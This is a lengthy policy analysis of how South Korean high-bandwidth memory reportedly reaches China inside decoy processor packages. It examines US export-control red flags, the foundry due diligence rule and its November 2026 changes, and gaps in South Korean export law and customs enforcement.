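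Suppose a little-known South Korean design firm orders 60,000 stacks of HBM3E. The firm says it will build 10,000 packages with six stacks each, using a processor that performs 10 trillion 8-bit operations a second, like the one in the earlier example. No server manufacturer has announced a product that uses it. At the Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 a stack, the memory would be worth $240 million in China, less the value of any stacks broken during removal.

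The table compares this order with the relevant red flags, in the text as it stood in May 2026.

| Red flag | How it applies to the order |
|---|---|
| The order does not fit the buyer's needs or line of business | Applies: a processor this weak would leave most of the memory's speed unused |
| The customer has little or no business background | Applies to a new firm, less clearly to a founder with a long career in chips |
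| The buyer is reluctant to discuss end use, or evasive about whether the product is for export | The maker learns this only by asking |
| The customer declines testing that buyers normally request | Possible, since a decoy does not have to work well |
| The ultimate owner or user is uncertain | Applies if the order comes through a distributor that won't name its customer |
| The new customer's senior managers overlap with those of an Entity List company | Requires a background check |
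| A Chinese company's chip combines HBM with more than 50 billion transistors | Does not apply: the processor has too few transistors and the firm is Korean |

The first of these is enough to require the seller to ask questions. BIS illustrates the mismatch with a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Ordering top-grade memory for a processor that can barely use it is the same kind of mismatch. A seller may generally rely on what the customer says, with no duty to verify it, if there are no red flags. Once the seller learns of a red flag, it must ask about the end use, the end user and the final country of destination.

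The maker might then ask for the processor's specifications, a working sample and the names of the companies that intend to buy it. The design firm could have a good explanation, since some scientific calculations need a lot of data for each operation and a chip built for them might look strange beside an AI processor. If a laboratory confirmed that it had ordered the chips and had a use for them, the maker could reasonably go ahead.

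A brochure and a signed assurance should not be enough to explain a red flag. BIS's *Know Your Customer Resources* advises sellers to obtain an end-use certificate and keep copies of all communications, but a smuggler would presumably sign a false certificate. The certificate is more useful afterwards, as evidence that he lied. If the red flag remains unexplained, BIS's guidance tells the seller to refrain from the sale or to submit the facts to the agency, for instance in a licence application. A seller who goes ahead anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" if the memory then reaches a prohibited buyer.

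The maker also can't protect itself by keeping its staff ignorant. BIS gives the example of a company that has its sales staff tell customers not to discuss the real end use. Such a policy would usually count against the company in an enforcement case. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, which could matter here because the smuggler with the design firm reportedly has a background in the Korean chip industry. Nothing published suggests that anyone at Samsung or SK hynix knew about his business, but an investigator would want to know who handled his orders and what he told them.

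If a distributor combines a suspicious order with those of ten other customers, the maker sees only a large purchase by a familiar company. The distributor has the information that makes the order suspicious and the duty to follow it up. But BIS treats an unknown ultimate user as a red flag in itself, particularly for advanced computing items, because their sellers would typically know who the user is.

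The press coverage has also made it less plausible for a maker to claim surprise. Before SemiAnalysis described the CoAsia and Faraday packages in April 2025, a salesperson might have assumed that a weak processor with a lot of HBM was just a bad product. After November 2026, that is much harder to believe of anyone who sells Korean memory. The coverage does not prove that a maker knew about a particular buyer's plans, but it gives the maker a reason to ask about them.

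### The TSMC precedent

Press accounts of the smuggling compare the memory makers with TSMC. After TSMC's chips turned up in Huawei products in 2024, the US government investigated the company and then ordered it to stop exporting AI chips to China. 서 and 한 cite The Information's warning that Samsung and SK hynix could face US scrutiny if their memory appears in Chinese AI chips, even if they never sold it to China themselves.

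According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei's orders to TSMC came through Sophgo, so Huawei was not the customer on paper either. In January 2025, BIS adopted the foundry due diligence rule, which puts the burden of proof on the makers and packagers of advanced logic chips. SemiAnalysis also reported a $1 billion fine, but neither Korean article mentions a penalty or settlement, so the amount should be treated as one firm's figure unless an official order confirms it.

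The comparison holds on the point that matters most to the memory makers' lawyers. A foreign manufacturer faced an investigation and new restrictions even though Huawei got its product through an intermediary. The physical evidence is also similar, as TechInsights has already found Samsung and SK hynix memory in Huawei's Ascend 910C.

But that memory is weaker evidence than TSMC's dies were, because it could come from the stockpile that Chinese companies bought before the controls. Its presence in an Ascend chip may mean that somebody passed stock on to Huawei in breach of the older restrictions, though it does not show that the memory maker sold anything improperly.

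TSMC also had more information about its product than a memory maker has. A contract chipmaker manufactures each processor from the customer's layout file, so it can examine what it is making. BIS describes two ways for the foundry to count the transistors. It can multiply the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the area of the die, or run standard design tools on the layout. A memory maker can't learn anything comparable from a stack of HBM3E, so it has to ask the customer about the processor the stack will be used with.

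The US order to TSMC would also be hard to apply to the memory makers. BIS could order TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China because some of that trade was still lawful. The memory makers already need a licence to send HBM3E there, and BIS applies a presumption of denial to Chinese companies. To disrupt the decoy route, an order would have to restrict sales to buyers in South Korea, Taiwan or Southeast Asia. A broad order would also disrupt supplies to the packaging lines in Taiwan that mount Korean memory beside American companies' processors. A penalty for past sales, or an order restricting sales to named buyers, seems more likely than an order like TSMC's.

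### Checks open to a memory maker

A maker can refuse a small customer it has doubts about without waiting for BIS. HBM is scarce worldwide, so another buyer will take the stacks and the refusal should cost the maker little. Samsung had less reason to be selective in late 2024, when it had spare memory and few Western AI customers.

The cheapest check is to find out who the buyer is. Company registers, interviews and a visit to the premises would expose a shell company with no engineers. They would be less likely to expose the business in The Information's report, which looks ordinary on paper and has a founder who knows the industry. Checking only at the first order would also miss a later change of owner. The smuggler plans to sell most of his stake next year, and whoever buys it could inherit an approved account with a memory maker. A BIS red flag requires a seller who knows that a customer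 has an owner on the Entity List to find out how large the owner's stake is, but the agency suspended it until 9 November 2026.

Comparing the memory with the processor is a more direct test for decoys. A maker can divide the package's memory bandwidth by the number of operations the processor performs each second. For the imagined order, that gives:

7,200 billion bytes ÷ 10 trillion operations = 0.72 bytes per operation

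A processor at the main US threshold with the same memory would score 0.012. The sixtyfold difference doesn't prove smuggling, but it would justify holding the order until the customer explains it. The test works best against crude decoys. A decoy ten times more powerful would score 0.072, and with six stacks worth $24,000 in China, a smuggler could afford to spend more on the chip he throws away. The maker would also need to test a sample, since a dishonest firm can invent a specification. Asking who buys the finished processors would catch some of the decoys that pass the test, because even a better decoy has no customers outside the scheme.

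Tracing works later in the chain. If a maker records which serial numbers or production batches it sold to which buyer, it can identify the buyer when a stack turns up in a Huawei chip. With such records and readable markings on the stacks, the Ascend 910C teardowns might have shown whether the memory came from a lawful sale in 2024 or from a later package. Tracing would not stop the first shipment, and it depends on somebody obtaining a smuggled stack and passing on the details, but it could deter the people who place the orders. The smuggler who talked to The Information was worried that the authorities would notice him, and a record linking his firm to memory in an Ascend chip would make that much more likely.

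Distributors need a separate check, because they can make the other checks useless. A maker could forbid resale, reserve the right to inspect distributors' records and require them to name the final customer for every order. It could also sell HBM only to the companies that design the chips. BIS already imposes that condition in License Exception HBM, though the exception does not cover HBM3E. Direct sales would have closed the route that SemiAnalysis described in 2025, in which Samsung's distributor shipped to Faraday. They would not stop a design firm that orders from the maker in its own name, as the firm in the 2026 report may do.

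## South Korea's export controls and its government's response

South Korea's export controls have their own licences, penalties and list of controlled goods. The list does not appear to include high-bandwidth memory. If it doesn't, a package with a decoy processor can leave a Korean port for Hong Kong without breaking any Korean licensing rule, and only US law restricts the shipment.

### The law and the agencies

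The controls are based on the *Foreign Trade Act* (2016), which is mainly a law for encouraging trade. Article 1, in the 2016 English version, gives the Act's purpose as helping the economy grow "by promoting foreign trade". Under the Act, an exporter needs a licence for any strategic item, meaning a weapon or a dual-use product (one with both civilian and military uses).

An unlisted product can also need a licence, called a catch-all permit. According to *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026), a newsletter from the Seoul law firm Yoon & Yang, this applies to goods that are used, or could be diverted, to make or use weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. The licence requirements for listed and unlisted products also cover software and technical data.

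The trade ministry (산업통상부) is the main authority for dual-use goods and keeps the list of strategic items in a regulation called the Public Notice on Export and Import of Strategic Items. The Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry (무역안보관리원) helps exporters work out whether a product is on the list. The Korea Customs Service looks for unlicensed shipments, and prosecutors bring criminal cases.

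Exporters usually classify their own products. The agency runs a website for this, which 무역안보관리원's *Yestrade 자가판정 시스템 이용 매뉴얼* (2026) explains. The exporter searches the list by product name, control number or customs code and picks the closest entry. The exporter then answers questions about the product's technical specifications. Each "yes" leads to a more detailed question, and the product counts as strategic only if it meets every condition of the entry. The exporter then registers the result and receives a certificate. An exporter who is unsure must ask for an expert classification instead. The manual warns that some sellers of used machine tools declared them uncontrolled without checking the criteria and were punished under the Foreign Trade Act.

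A firm exporting decoy packages could answer every question truthfully and still get a certificate stating that the product is not a strategic item. The certificate would be no defence under US law, but it might reassure a freight company or a bank.

### Whether the list includes HBM

The Korean list does cover powerful AI processors. *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), from the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL), describes a revision that the trade ministry proposed on 13 July 2026. Under the existing entry, an AI chip is a strategic item only if its total processing performance (TPP) is 6,000 or more and it can exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. The revision would drop the data-transfer condition. The ministry expected the change to take effect on 1 September 2026, but whether it did is unconfirmed.

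Neither version would cover a decoy package. The hypothetical package described earlier has a TPP of 80. If the ministry calculates TPP the same way BIS does, the Korean threshold of 6,000 is 75 times as high. A smuggler could raise the decoy's TPP seventyfold, to 5,600, and stay below that threshold, although the chip would then exceed the main US threshold of 4,800.

That leaves the memory. Three pieces of evidence suggest that HBM has no entry of its own on the Korean list.

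The first is where the list comes from. Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), a legal guide, explains that the ministry periodically updates it to match four international agreements on export control, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. The United States wrote its HBM control on its own, so following those agreements would not have brought the control into Korean law.

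The ministry responded to the US rule by helping Korean companies adjust to it, and gave no sign of planning to adopt the same control. In December 2024 it said it expected to limit the effect on these companies by switching to export methods that the US rules permitted, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minimizing Impact on Korean Companies from US HBM Export Controls*, and it opened a consultation service for them.

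BKL's summary of the 2026 revision also mentions no entry for HBM, although it discusses AI chips and chipmaking equipment in some detail. This is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence, because a summary of changes would leave out an existing entry that the ministry had not changed. Annex 2 of the Public Notice, which lists dual-use items, would settle the question. Until someone points to an HBM entry there, the better reading is that only US law restricts the export of Korean memory to China.

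The table shows what this means for four kinds of shipment from South Korea.

| Shipment | Korean licence | US licence |
|---|---|---|
| Loose HBM3E to a packager in Taiwan | Apparently not needed | Ordinarily not needed, unless the exporter has reason to know that a Chinese company is behind the order |
| Loose HBM3E to Hong Kong | Apparently not needed | Needed |
| HBM3E with a decoy processor to Hong Kong | Apparently not needed | Depends on whether processing is the dominant function |
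| AI processor with a TPP of 6,000 or more to Hong Kong | Needed, if it also meets any interconnect condition in force | Needed |

The second row is the most surprising because Washington treats loose HBM3E bound for Hong Kong as plainly controlled, yet exporting it apparently requires no Korean licence. Smugglers in South Korea use decoy processors to get around US rules, and perhaps to avoid attention, rather than because Korean law makes them necessary.

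### The catch-all permit and China

A catch-all permit could in principle cover goods that the list leaves out, but the procedure is poorly suited to shipments to China or Hong Kong. The agency's manual directs exporters to use it for shipments to five countries of concern. According to BKL, the five countries that exporters must choose from on the revised classification form for catch-all goods are Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus, not China or Hong Kong.

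The Act's wider test concerns weapons of mass destruction. The smugglers' reported buyers are Huawei's customers, who want memory for AI chips, and an AI data centre is not a weapons programme. The test could apply to an exporter who knew that the memory was going into a computer for designing nuclear weapons or missiles, but nothing in the November reports suggests such a use.

South Korea has used the catch-all permit much more broadly against Russia. The number of items that need the permit for export to Russia rose from 57 in 2022 to 1,402, according to Yoon & Yang. The Asia Business Daily's *Russia Tightens Export Controls... Military-Use Possible Items Must Obtain Permission* reports that the longer list also applies to Belarus and includes metal-cutting machines, parts for optical devices and sensors. These are ordinary industrial goods, so the permit can evidently cover more than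 products made for weapons. Extending it to HBM for China would be a far bigger political decision, given how much South Korea sells there.

The government could also put HBM on its main list without waiting for an international agreement. In July 2024 it amended the Act's enforcement decree to allow unilateral controls, according to the Chambers guide. It appears not to have used that power before the guide came out in 2025.

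### Other offences and penalties

A smuggler could still break Korean law by lying to customs. The reported packages go to Hong Kong declared as processors, which may not be false, since each one does contain a processor. The declared value might be false, though none of the press accounts gives it. Even at the price the smuggler paid, the memory would probably cost far more than the processor beside it, so an exporter who declared only the price of a cheap server chip would be greatly understating the shipment's value.

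If HBM were a strategic item, the penalties would be heavier. According to Chambers, exporting strategic items without a licence to aid weapons proliferation carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to five times the value of the goods. A smuggler motivated only by money would be hard to convict on that charge. But Yoon & Yang warn that an exporter who did not mean to evade the controls can still face criminal penalties and a ban of up to three years on exporting strategic items.

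Yulchon's *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026), another law firm's review of recent cases, finds that courts are often lenient, imposing fines or suspended sentences even for large unlicensed exports. Such sentences may not deter smugglers. Someone who can sell a stack for $4,000 may regard a fine as a business cost, but would find a real risk of prison harder to accept.

Exporters of strategic items must also verify the identity of the purchaser, the consignee and the end user before they apply for a licence. If they later doubt any of these, or the intended use, they must stop exporting to that party and consult the licensing authority, even after the deal is done. The July 2026 revision would move these duties from a form that exporters sign into the Public Notice itself, which BKL expects to change little in daily practice. A seller who carried out these checks carefully would have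 a fair chance of discovering that a design firm's processors had no real buyers. But the checks are required only for strategic items, so a company that sells HBM to such a firm apparently has no obligation under Korean law to make them.

### Official statements since 2 November 2026

South Korean officials do not appear to have commented publicly on the smuggling reports. 서's account of 3 November quotes no Korean official. A limited search of Korean news on 6 December 2026, using the names of the trade ministry and the customs service, found no statement from either. The search did not separately cover the Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry, questions in the National Assembly or talks with Washington, so it could have missed news about any of these.

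The ministry was faster in December 2024, when it responded to the US rule as soon as Washington announced it. That rule directly affected what Samsung and SK hynix could sell, and the companies needed to know what to do. In November 2026 the ministry had a foreign press report that named neither the smugglers nor a company to investigate. If the conduct was legal under Korean law, the ministry may also have been unsure whether it had anything to announce.

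The government may be acting without saying so publicly, because investigators rarely announce a case before they finish it. The customs service works with South Korea's National Intelligence Service and with US Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, according to Yoon & Yang. It could therefore give US agencies a suspicious exporter's name without announcing it, and might do so even if the exporter had broken no Korean law.

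A change in the rules would also have taken longer than five weeks. The ministry proposed its last revision on 13 July 2026 and expected it to take effect 50 days later. On the same timetable, a proposal on 3 November to add HBM to the list would have taken effect on 23 December. Officials would have had to publish the proposal for comment well before then, however, and the search found no such proposal.

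### What customs has been catching

The customs service was expanding its work on trade security before the reports appeared. It set up a special task force in February 2025 and placed investigation units at the Incheon, Busan and Seoul customs offices that December. In February 2026 it created a permanent Trade Security Investigation Division.

From January to May 2026, the Korea Customs Service detected trade-security offences worth 770.3 billion won, already more than the 655.6 billion won for the whole of 2025. 오 (2026) reported for the news agency Newspim, in *관세청, 7703억 규모 무역안보 침해 범죄 적발...5개월 만에 최대*, that 527.3 billion won of this came from 20 cases of foreign goods passed off as Korean. Illegal exports of strategic items made up the remaining 243.0 billion won, a figure Yoon & Yang give separately.

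The US government is sensitive about foreign goods being passed off as Korean, because Chinese exporters can use the practice to avoid high US tariffs. In August 2026 the White House said that Chinese exporters were sending goods through more than 40 countries, and it named the semiconductor belt in Gyeonggi Province, near Seoul, as a possible channel, according to 서울신문's *美백악관, 경기 반도체벨트 지목 “중국산 불법 관세 회피 통로”* (2026). Although it mentioned semiconductors, this complaint was about Chinese goods bound for the United States and is separate from the reports of Korean HBM smuggled to China.

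In October 2026 the lawmaker Kim Do-eup released figures covering only illegal exports of strategic items. 서울신문's *전략물자 불법수출 4년 새 134배…김도읍 의원 “대응역량 강화 시급”* (2026) reports 136 cases worth 1.2464 trillion won over five years. About 66 percent of that value, 819.9 billion won, came in the first eight months of 2026. Kim called for more capacity to respond and pointed out that only three staff were seconded to customs.

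These figures are not evidence of HBM smuggling. Kim released them three weeks before The Information's report, and it has not been established what goods the 136 cases involved, though the newspaper mentions exports diverted to Russia. If HBM is not a strategic item, a shipment of it to China would not normally count in the total.

The rise is an uncertain measure even of illegal exports in general. If Kim and the customs service count the same offences, the total grew by 819.9 − 243.0 = 576.9 billion won between the end of May and the end of August, or about 192 billion won a month, compared with 49 billion won a month earlier in the year. A few very large cases could explain the jump, as could a difference in what the two totals include. The increase since 2022 may also partly reflect the longer list of goods that need a permit for Russia, because exports that were previously legal without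 a permit became violations. Yoon & Yang describe companies that were caught because they hadn't noticed their products had become controlled.

The customs service also has its own investigators at the main ports and airports, so the three seconded staff are not the whole enforcement effort. Still, three is a small number for advising on which cargo might be strategic. Decoy packages would be especially difficult to spot, because opening the box would not be enough. An officer would have to read the specification to learn that the processor was too weak to justify the memory beside it. Even if the officer worked this out, the apparent gap in Korean law would remain. More staff would help South Korea enforce its own list, but they could not seize HBM for lacking a licence that Korean law doesn't require.

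### The April 2026 dialogue with chip companies

The trade ministry already had a forum for discussing the reports with the memory makers. On 28 April 2026 it held its first public-private dialogue on trade security at the offices of the Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry in Seoul. Ten major companies in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology attended, along with industry associations, according to *美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화* (안, 2026) in the technology daily ETNews. The article does not name the companies.

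Officials briefed the companies on proposed US legislation to control chip exports and on new Chinese rules on supply chain security. They also discussed the controls on semiconductors, AI and quantum technology coming up in international negotiations, and how the companies might respond. The ministry wanted to involve industry during those negotiations instead of waiting for complaints once the rules were final. Yang Gi-uk, the ministry official responsible for industrial and resource security, said that the government would put the national interest first and help exporters keep their technological lead.

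The ministry also planned to set up a hotline with the industry associations by the end of June for urgent trade-security problems. If it did, Samsung or SK hynix could have used it on 3 November to ask what the government knew about the design firm in the reports. No such call has been reported, though the companies would have little reason to publicise one.

By 안's account, the April meeting was mainly about the risk that Korean companies might break complicated foreign rules by accident and face fines, export restrictions or blacklisting. Nothing in the account suggests that the meeting dealt with smuggling. After the November reports, compliance advice would also have to cover customers.

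### Seoul's competing interests

South Korea has an unusual amount at stake in the chip trade. Semiconductors accounted for more than $34.1 billion of its $71.4 billion in exports in the first 20 days of September 2026, or about 48 percent, according to 서울신문's *반도체 수출 첫 300억 달러 돌파…9월 중순 수출 714억 달러 ‘역대 최대’* (2026). An American measure that slowed HBM shipments, even briefly, would be a problem for the whole economy as well as for two companies.

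Washington also has more direct leverage over those companies, because their plants in China depend on equipment that needs US approval. Semicon Leaders Asia's *U.S. Approves Limited Chip Equipment Exports to China for 2026* (2025) reported that the United States had approved shipments of this equipment to Samsung and SK hynix for 2026. A headline in 이 and 임 (2026), published in the South Korean foreign ministry's economic security centre's *경제안보 Review*, calls this a blanket approval for the year. Unless the US government has since extended it, the companies need a new decision for 2027. The smuggling reports came out about two months before the approval was due to expire, a bad time for Seoul to argue with Washington over who is responsible for Korean memory.

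China gives Seoul a reason to be cautious about imposing its own HBM controls. It has been an important market for memory, particularly Samsung's, and Beijing has its own supply-chain rules, which South Korea's trade ministry thought serious enough to raise with companies in April. As long as the HBM restrictions are American, Seoul can tell Beijing that Korean companies have no choice but to comply. If Seoul imposed its own controls, Chinese officials could hold it responsible.

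Some in the government see HBM as a source of bargaining power. *미국발 AI 경쟁의 새로운 국면* (이, 2026), an analysis for the same foreign ministry centre, argued that South Korea should use its indispensable position in HBM. It also discusses the competition for investment that American tariffs cause among allies, and notes that in January 2026 the United States formally allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that carries HBM. Korean companies can thus profit from Chinese demand for AI with Washington's approval. Seoul would be in a weaker position to ask for more such exceptions if large quantities of Korean memory were also reaching China without permission.

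South Korea would gain very little by protecting the smugglers. The memory makers sell the stacks at their normal price, which other buyers would also pay, and the smugglers and brokers keep the markup. Seoul's harder choice is how much to burden lawful trade in order to stop the smuggling. Exporters need a licence for a strategic item whatever the buyer's reputation, so listing HBM as one could add paperwork for stacks sent to Taiwan for packaging, unless the ministry found a way to exempt them.

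## US rules and enforcement after the reports

BIS and the Commerce Department do not appear to have responded publicly to The Information's report. A single news search on 6 December 2026 found no statement from either about memory smuggled in packages. The search could have missed a remark in a speech or at a trade conference, and it would have missed any private letter from BIS to a memory maker or a packager.

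On 16 November, two weeks after the report, the US government took two actions on AI chips. BIS filed a long rule that affects chip packaging, and the Commerce and Justice departments published a joint statement about chip smuggling. The statement doesn't mention memory, and no published account connects the rule with the reports.

### What the November rule is for

BIS announced the rule in a press release dated Sunday 15 November and filed it for public inspection the next day. It took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Because it is an interim final rule, it applied before any public comment. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, and can revise the rule afterwards.

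The US rules mainly concern remote access, which lets Chinese companies that can't import the best AI chips rent time on them in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that position by requiring an exporter to get a licence if it knows that AI chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies or others with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

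"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, the equivalent of 2,500 processors exactly at the main US threshold of 4,800. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. According to Morrison Foerster, it also does not cover 3A090.c, the entry for HBM. Memory cannot do calculations on its own, so customers would not rent it separately for computing.

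The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives remote computing as the reason for the rule and does not mention HBM. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for BIS.

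Reporters also pointed to other causes for the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, focused on data centres. Wiley called the rule long-awaited, which suggests that the Nvidia affair may have affected its timing more than its contents. The rule amends ten parts of the EAR, and the government is unlikely to have drafted all of that in the two weeks after The Information's report.

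### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies that are headquartered in the United States or have their ultimate parent there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The requirement in the November rule appears to cover processors and not loose memory. BIS put it in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) of the EAR, the same paragraph it used in January 2025 for a worldwide licence requirement on AI processors and the computers that contain them. The agency's summary of the November rule doesn't mention HBM in connection with the requirement. If that reading is right, the rule changes nothing for a memory maker that sends HBM3E to a packager in Malaysia, even though some of the packaging in the reported smuggling scheme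 takes place in Southeast Asia.

BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It said it would consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower standing in the US export control system and penalties for the foreign companies involved. South Korea is not one of the five named countries, but the threat is not limited to them. If the South Korean government let its packagers ignore the new restrictions, it would risk harming its largest export industry. BIS would have weaker grounds for such measures if the memory left in packages that the rule doesn't restrict, since nobody would have evaded the rule.

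### The foundry due diligence rule

The November rule's packaging provisions amend the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025. Foundries make logic dies to other companies' designs and often ship them elsewhere for packaging, so a foundry may not know what the finished chip can do. Contracts could also forbid a foundry from studying its customer's design files. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a customer who orders a die with just few enough transistors to avoid suspicion, then has a packager build it into a much more powerful chip.

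BIS already had a red flag for such orders, which applied to chips that combine HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. By January 2025 it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which the red flag did not cover, could also reach the threshold for a controlled AI processor. Months after the TSMC case came to light, BIS said that the risk of designers misdescribing their chips "is not hypothetical", and cited Chinese companies' use of shell companies and foreign subsidiaries.

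The 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. It covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, along with any that use non-planar transistors. When a foundry or a packaging and test firm (OSAT) exports such a chip, BIS presumes that it belongs under 3A090.a, the entry for the most powerful AI processors, and that its designer intends it for data centres. A tiny processor with a TPP of 80 counts as a controlled AI chip until somebody rebuts the presumption, which the 2025 rule allowed in three ways:

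- **Through the designer.** The company that designed the chip is on BIS's list of approved designers, or qualifies as an "authorized" designer because of where it is based and what it reports.
- **Through the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package is below a limit on transistors.
- **Through the packager.** An OSAT on BIS's approved list packages the chip and gives the same attestation.

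The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. For packages with HBM, it stays at 30 billion. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the new limits as an extension of the older red flag to smaller chips. The limit presumably applies only to the logic dies, because each memory cell in a stack has its own transistor, and a single stack of HBM3E would put any package far over the limit if memory counted.

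A decoy processor would pass easily. Suppose that a 16-nanometre process fits 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, a round figure for illustration, and that the decoy die measures 100 square millimetres:

30 million × 100 = 3 billion transistors

The package contains a tenth of the transistors that the limit allows, so the packager could sign an honest attestation. BIS asks for the transistor count but not whether the processor can use the memory.

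### Approved and authorised companies

BIS's original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, MediaTek and Micron. None was South Korean. Other companies can apply to join the list, and BIS examines their ownership, compliance record and customers, among other things. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country is not eligible.

Authorised status is much easier to get. Until the end of 2026, it is open to any designer headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, provided the designer has no parent in Macau or a D:5 country and agrees to give the foundry information to pass on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The two groups contain most close US partners, and South Korea is in A:5. Under the 2025 rule, this access was to end on 13 April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC)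 Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, to give companies more time to apply for approval and BIS more time to process the applications. After that, a designer will be authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from its application.

An investigator could use the foundry's reports. Every quarter, a foundry that makes chips covered by the presumption for an authorised designer must give BIS the designer's name and address, the product names and the quantity sold. It must also send a vetting form recording whether the company looks genuine, whether it appears on a US screening list and whether anybody seems to be overpaying. The report for August to October 2026 was due by 30 November. If the design firm in The Information's story ordered a 16-nanometre processor and relied on authorised status, BIS should already have its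 name on file.

But the foundries' quarterly reports cover processors. A foundry may never handle the memory, and a small order for an unremarkable chip gives it little reason for suspicion. The packager is better placed to notice a problem because it mounts the six stacks of HBM3E, but BIS made foundries responsible for the reports because there are so few of them. An official would have to combine the foundry's report with sales records from Samsung or SK hynix to see that a company with a very weak processor was buying a great deal of memory.

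### What changed for designers on 19 November

The November rule keeps the presumption but removes ways of rebutting it for designers in certain countries. An attestation from the foundry or the approved packager no longer rebuts it if the designer is located, or has its ultimate parent, in a country of concern (groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia) or in one of the five added countries, as 이 reported in ETNews on 17 November. Such a designer can rebut the presumption only through its own status with BIS.

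That rules out every option for a Chinese-owned designer, because its parent disqualifies it from both authorisation and the approved list. Before November, an approved packager could still vouch for its smaller chips. A designer headquartered in Singapore with no Chinese parent can't be authorised either, because Singapore is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5, but it can apply for approval.

이 describes the target as Chinese investors who set up a front company in Southeast Asia, split a design so that each chip stays below the transistor limit, and have a South Korean or Taiwanese foundry make the chips, which they could then combine into AI processors. BIS describes a similar target more generally, saying it wants oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip production in other countries. In both accounts, the front company wants computing power. The decoy scheme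 also relies on a design company that looks ordinary, but its owner throws the processors away.

Senators pressed for tighter controls in June 2026, and Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, did so in August, both before The Information's report. Chen (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly weighs tougher AI chip export curbs*, reported in June that Taiwan's government was also considering much stricter limits on AI chip exports to China, closer to the American ones, partly to combat semiconductor smuggling. Taiwan does much of the world's advanced packaging, so controls there could matter more to the smugglers than another US rule, provided that they covered packaged memory as well as the AI chips in Chen's report.

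The November rule also weakened the foundry rule in one respect, by formally rescinding the worldwide licence requirement for controlled AI processors. BIS wrote the foundry rule expecting that requirement to take effect beside it, under the AI Diffusion Rule of the same month, but never enforced the requirement. A chip presumed to be an AI processor therefore seems to need a licence to go to the countries of concern and the five added ones, but not to go from a foundry in Taiwan to a packager in South Korea.

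### The South Korean packagers

Six of the 24 packaging firms on BIS's approved list are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. They remain on the list but can no longer use their approval on behalf of customers in the affected countries.

이 calls the approved packager's attestation a fast track, used mainly by small chip designers without approved status, and reports a concern that its closure will hurt Samsung's foundry business as well as the packagers. Samsung could previously attest to a chip either as the foundry that packaged it or as an approved packager, so it is exposed in both roles. A small Malaysian company that used to send its 14-nanometre design to Samsung and get the finished chips without a licence must now obtain BIS's approval as a designer, or Samsung must apply for a licence to deliver them.

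The amount of business at stake is unclear. It would depend on how many customers the six firms have in the affected countries and how many of those use processes of 16/14 nanometres or better. Chips made with older processes are unaffected, as are customers in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the United States, who probably include most of the large ones.

A packager's place on the approved list is weak evidence that it would refuse to package a decoy. BIS chose companies it trusted to report accurately what was in a package. SPIL, the packager that SemiAnalysis named in the 2025 case, belongs to ASE Technology Holding, which is on the list. No known rule required SPIL to refuse the work, and an accurate transistor count would not have revealed anything wrong.

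### Three decoy packages

Three hypothetical packages each have six stacks of HBM3E beside a processor with a TPP of 80, like the one in the earlier examples. An approved South Korean packager assembles all three and is asked to ship them to Hong Kong. The processors differ in how they were made and who designed them.

| Decoy package | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
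| Older-node die (28-nanometre, planar), designer in any country | No presumption | No presumption |
| 16-nanometre die, South Korean designer | Designer's status or packager's attestation rebuts the presumption | The same, but from 2027 authorised status requires an application |
| 16-nanometre die, Singapore designer | Packager's attestation rebuts the presumption | Presumed to be an AI processor unless BIS has approved the designer |

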